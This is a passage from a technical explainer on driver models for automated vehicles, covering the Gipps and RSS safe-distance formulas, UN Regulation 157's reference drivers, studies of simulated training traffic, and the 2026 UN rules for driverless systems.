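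If the automated car is travelling at 25 m/s and the approaching car at 35 m/s, the approaching car gains 4 m in the first 0.4 s and another 16.7 m while braking to 25 m/s. A gap of 25 m must remain, so the system needs a gap of about 46 m before it starts.

This rule limits what a lane change may require of any driver, but it does not predict what the particular driver will do. A learned model could add that prediction, for example that this driver is speeding up to close the gap. The safest way to combine them is probably to allow only lane changes that the rule permits, and to let the learned prediction cancel any of those.

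### Simulating traffic

An automated car trained in realistic-looking simulated traffic can still be poorly prepared to drive among human drivers. Jiang and colleagues tested this with the three formulas, three networks and two random models whose crash rates appeared earlier. They used each model to simulate the traffic around an automated car, which learned by trial and error to drive fast without crashing. They did three training runs of 40,000 steps with each traffic model. They then tested every trained car in all eight kinds of traffic, using versions of the models fitted to held-back recordings.

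The researchers tested whether the usual measures of realism would identify the best traffic for training a car. Each measure received a regret score, which is 0 if the traffic model it ranks highest produces the best-trained car and 1 if that model produces the worst. No measure was reliable. The regret of the Fréchet distance, a common way to compare generated data with real data, ranged from 0 to 0.85 depending only on the size of the network used to summarize the trajectories.

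One measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, did work on the highway. It compares driving statistics, and it had rated the MLP closest to human drivers. Its regret was 0.00, so the MLP, the network that crashed most often, produced the best training traffic or very nearly the best. In a second experiment, in which a robot learned to take an object from a person's hand, the corresponding measure ranked the worst model highest.

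The Gipps traffic looked natural in the researchers' videos, but cars trained in traffic from the three formulas generally did worse when they met traffic from the networks. Cars trained with the networks coped fairly well with the formulas. Jiang and colleagues suggest that cars learn more from difficult traffic. Difficulty alone isn't enough, since training among the random drivers, which crashed even more often, gave poor results. Training in the same kind of traffic as the test wasn't always best either. In IDM traffic, cars trained with the Gipps model, the Krauss model or any of the networks all earned higher rewards than the car trained with the IDM.

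The study is weaker as a test of how realistic the Gipps model can be. The researchers fitted only its standstill margin and desired speed, and fixed the reaction time at 0.6 s, the follower's braking at 3.4 m/s² and the leader's assumed braking at 3 m/s². With these values, the steady-gap formula gives a follower at 30 m/s a gap of only about 9 m plus a margin of about 2.5 m, or 0.4 s of travel. The researchers also treated any driver at least 25 m behind the leader as driving freely, although a car at 30 m/s covers 25 m in less than a second. Proper calibration would probably have made the Gipps traffic more realistic.

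Training and testing also call for different simulated drivers. Reckless traffic may be useful for training, but it makes a poor test, because a crash in which another vehicle rams the automated car without cause doesn't measure how well the automated car drives. Testers need simulated drivers who make human mistakes about as often as humans do, and who react plausibly when the automated car does something unusual. The nuPlan benchmark still uses the IDM for its simulated traffic. With a formula, a tester can easily lengthen every driver's reaction time to see the effect, but the *nuPlan-R* results indicate that the choice of traffic can change which planner looks best.

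### Setting the standard

Regulators can't wait for crash statistics to show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, cite an estimate that demonstrating this would take 100 automated vehicles driving day and night for about 225 years. Regulators can instead define the situations in which a car must avoid a crash, but to do so they need a model of which crashes are avoidable.

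Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, originally covered motorway driving up to 60 km/h, and a later version extends this to 130 km/h. The regulation sets minimum following distances for speeds up to 60 km/h. For a passenger car, the required time gap rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, where the distance is 26.7 m. With a reaction time of 1 s and equal braking rates, the Gipps model gives almost the same distance at 60 km/h, 25 m plus the standstill margin.

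The car must also avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it can, unless that leader has just cut in and shortened the gap. Gipps's proof makes the same exception, since it requires a safe starting distance. The required gap leaves some room for error. If the leader brakes from 60 km/h at 9 m/s², it stops in 15 m, so the follower has 42 m to stop, including the gap. A system that reacts after half a second needs to brake at only about 4 m/s².

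For a slower car that cuts in, the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if

TTC > v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35,

where v_rel is the closing speed in m/s and TTC is in seconds. The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s². Losing a closing speed of 10 m/s at that rate takes 8.3 m, which is 0.83 s of TTC. The other 0.35 s allows for detecting the car and building up the brakes. At this closing speed, a crash therefore counts as avoidable if the gap was more than about 11.8 m when the other car entered the lane. (The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s.)

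An annex describes a simulated "competent and careful" human driver as a reference. The automated car should avoid any crash that this driver would avoid. The driver notices a cut-in once the other car has moved more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. After a fixed response time, the driver brakes at up to about 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 s.

#### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

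Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a framework from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, is a set of rules that a developer can place on top of any driving program. It does not promise that no crash will happen, only that the automated car will not be the one that causes it. In the symbols used for the Gipps model, with ρ for the reaction time, its safe following distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2B) − v_L²/(2B̂).

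Gipps's stopping condition without the extra delay θ is

g ≥ (v + w)τ/2 + w²/(2B) − v_L²/(2B̂),

where w is the follower's speed at the end of the reaction time. If the follower accelerates at a until then, w equals v + aτ, and the first term becomes vτ + ½aτ². The two formulas are then identical.

At every step, the Gipps model takes the gap as given and solves for the highest safe speed w, while RSS assumes the worst w and solves for the gap at which the car has to start braking. RSS also doesn't let B exceed B̂, which removes the flaw that Lücken found in the Gipps model.

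Mattas and colleagues set ρ to 0.75 s, a to 3 m/s² and both braking rates to 6 m/s². With these values, the safe distance for a follower at 15 m/s behind a leader at 12 m/s is 24.9 m. The rule requires no action at a gap of 25 m, but at 24 m it requires braking at 6 m/s² or more.

Their alternative, the Fuzzy Safety Model, removes this jump. It computes one stopping distance for comfortable braking and another for hard braking, and between the two it brakes harder as the gap shrinks. In the same example, with their parameters, it brakes at about 1.8 m/s² at a gap of 30 m and 2.7 m/s² at 24 m. Regulation 157 now includes this model as a second reference driver.

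#### How well the reference drivers drive

Mattas and colleagues tested all four models on the highD recordings from German highways. They selected the 99 most severe cut-ins. The real drivers avoided a crash in all of them, so a good model should classify every one as avoidable. They also used 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in adjacent lanes, where nobody needed to brake for a cut-in.

| Model | Avoidable cut-ins classified as unavoidable (of 99) | Pairs in which the model braked needlessly (of 243,897) |
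|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula in Regulation 157 | 14 | 0 |
| Competent and careful driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins that the regulation's two models failed, no real driver braked harder than 3 m/s². The drivers had seen the maneuver coming and slowed down early. The Fuzzy Safety Model and RSS, which look further ahead, handled every cut-in, but they also braked when nothing happened. The Fuzzy Safety Model did so in 6.5% of the pairs, though mostly gently, while RSS did so less often but braked much harder.

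The highD data contain no crashes, so Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) used near-crashes in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. They reconstructed 38 dangerous cut-ins from videos of ordinary American drivers and replaced each driver's reaction with those of the two reference driver models. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 cut-ins would have ended in a crash.

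The competent and careful driver model braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it reacted, typically by half a second, and it crashed in three. The Fuzzy Safety Model had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of 38 events. In one case it braked for a car two lanes away. An automated car that only matched the competent and careful driver model could be less safe than the drivers in these videos, who were younger than average and probably not especially careful. The Fuzzy Safety Model may be an unfairly strict standard, because it can avoid crashes by braking for small movements that even a good driver would ignore.

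#### The UN rules of 2026

The newest UN rules rely less on any single model. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must build a safety case, a documented argument that their system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must monitor their vehicles on the road and show that their simulation tools are credible, and that their systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

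The rules are not yet in force as a binding regulation. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to draft Regulation No. 185. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can take effect around the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected this to take about a month.

Regulators have also not settled how a manufacturer should show that its car drives as well as a competent and careful human. One proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats that driver as a general, technology-neutral comparison, with no method presumed better than another. A UK proposal from May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, mentions reference drivers as one possible approach. The UN working party was still reviewing the guidance in September. If wording like this survives,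 manufacturers will be free to argue for a car's safety with a formula such as the Fuzzy Safety Model or with another method.

### What readability provides

Readable models are useful for automated driving because people can check their rules and investigate their failures. Anyone with the regulation and a calculator can check that a car 20 m behind its leader at 60 km/h is too close. The limits of the Gipps and RSS formulas follow from stated assumptions, so an engineer knows which assumption to examine when a crash happens anyway.

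Faults are also easier to trace in a model with explicit rules. Olleja and colleagues found that the competent and careful driver model's three crashes all involved cars that moved sideways quickly. The model reacts only to the other car's position in its lane, and always after the same delay, so it can't respond faster to a more urgent threat. They suggest adding the other car's sideways speed to the model. If an LSTM had the same fault, researchers could find in testing that it brakes late for fast cut-ins, but they would have no specific rule to correct. They would have to retrain it and check that nothing else had become worse.

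The same crashes also support the case for learned models. Human drivers anticipate a cut-in from a combination of small signs, and anyone writing a rule has to think of each sign in advance. The reference driver's rules, for example, leave out sideways speed. A network that receives the other car's full motion can learn that sideways speed matters without anyone specifying it, and can also learn when a car is only drifting. The Fuzzy Safety Model's thousands of needless reactions show how hard that distinction is to write as a rule.

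A readable rule can still be wrong. Every term in the RSS rule is open to inspection, yet a flaw in it appeared only in simulation. In some of the simulations by Mattas and colleagues, a fast car is about to pass a slower one that is drifting toward its lane. The fast car would get past in time if it kept its speed, but the RSS driver in the fast car brakes as a precaution, stays beside the other car for longer and collides with it.

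Olleja and colleagues point out that Regulation 157 gives the values for its competent and careful driver without citing sources or explaining the choice. The wording is also ambiguous. Olleja and colleagues describe a driver who needs 0.4 s to perceive the risk after the other car leaves the middle of its lane, while Mattas and colleagues describe one who perceives it after the car has moved a further 0.72 m sideways. The two descriptions agree only if the car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s. At half that speed, the driver in the second version reacts 0.4 s later than in the first.

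A readable speed rule also covers only one part of an automated car. The Gipps proof assumes an exact gap, but the car estimates the gap with sensors and software. If the software misses a motorcycle between the car and a truck, the rule will calculate a speed that is safe for following the truck but may be unsafe for following the motorcycle.

A safety standard can be easy to understand even when the car's control system is not. Mattas and colleagues stress that a manufacturer may use any control strategy that is at least as safe as the reference driver, so a regulator can apply the same cut-in test to a formula and to a network with a million weights. Because the regulator can't work out what a network will do between the tested situations, as it can with a formula, it has to run more tests or require a limit on the network's output.
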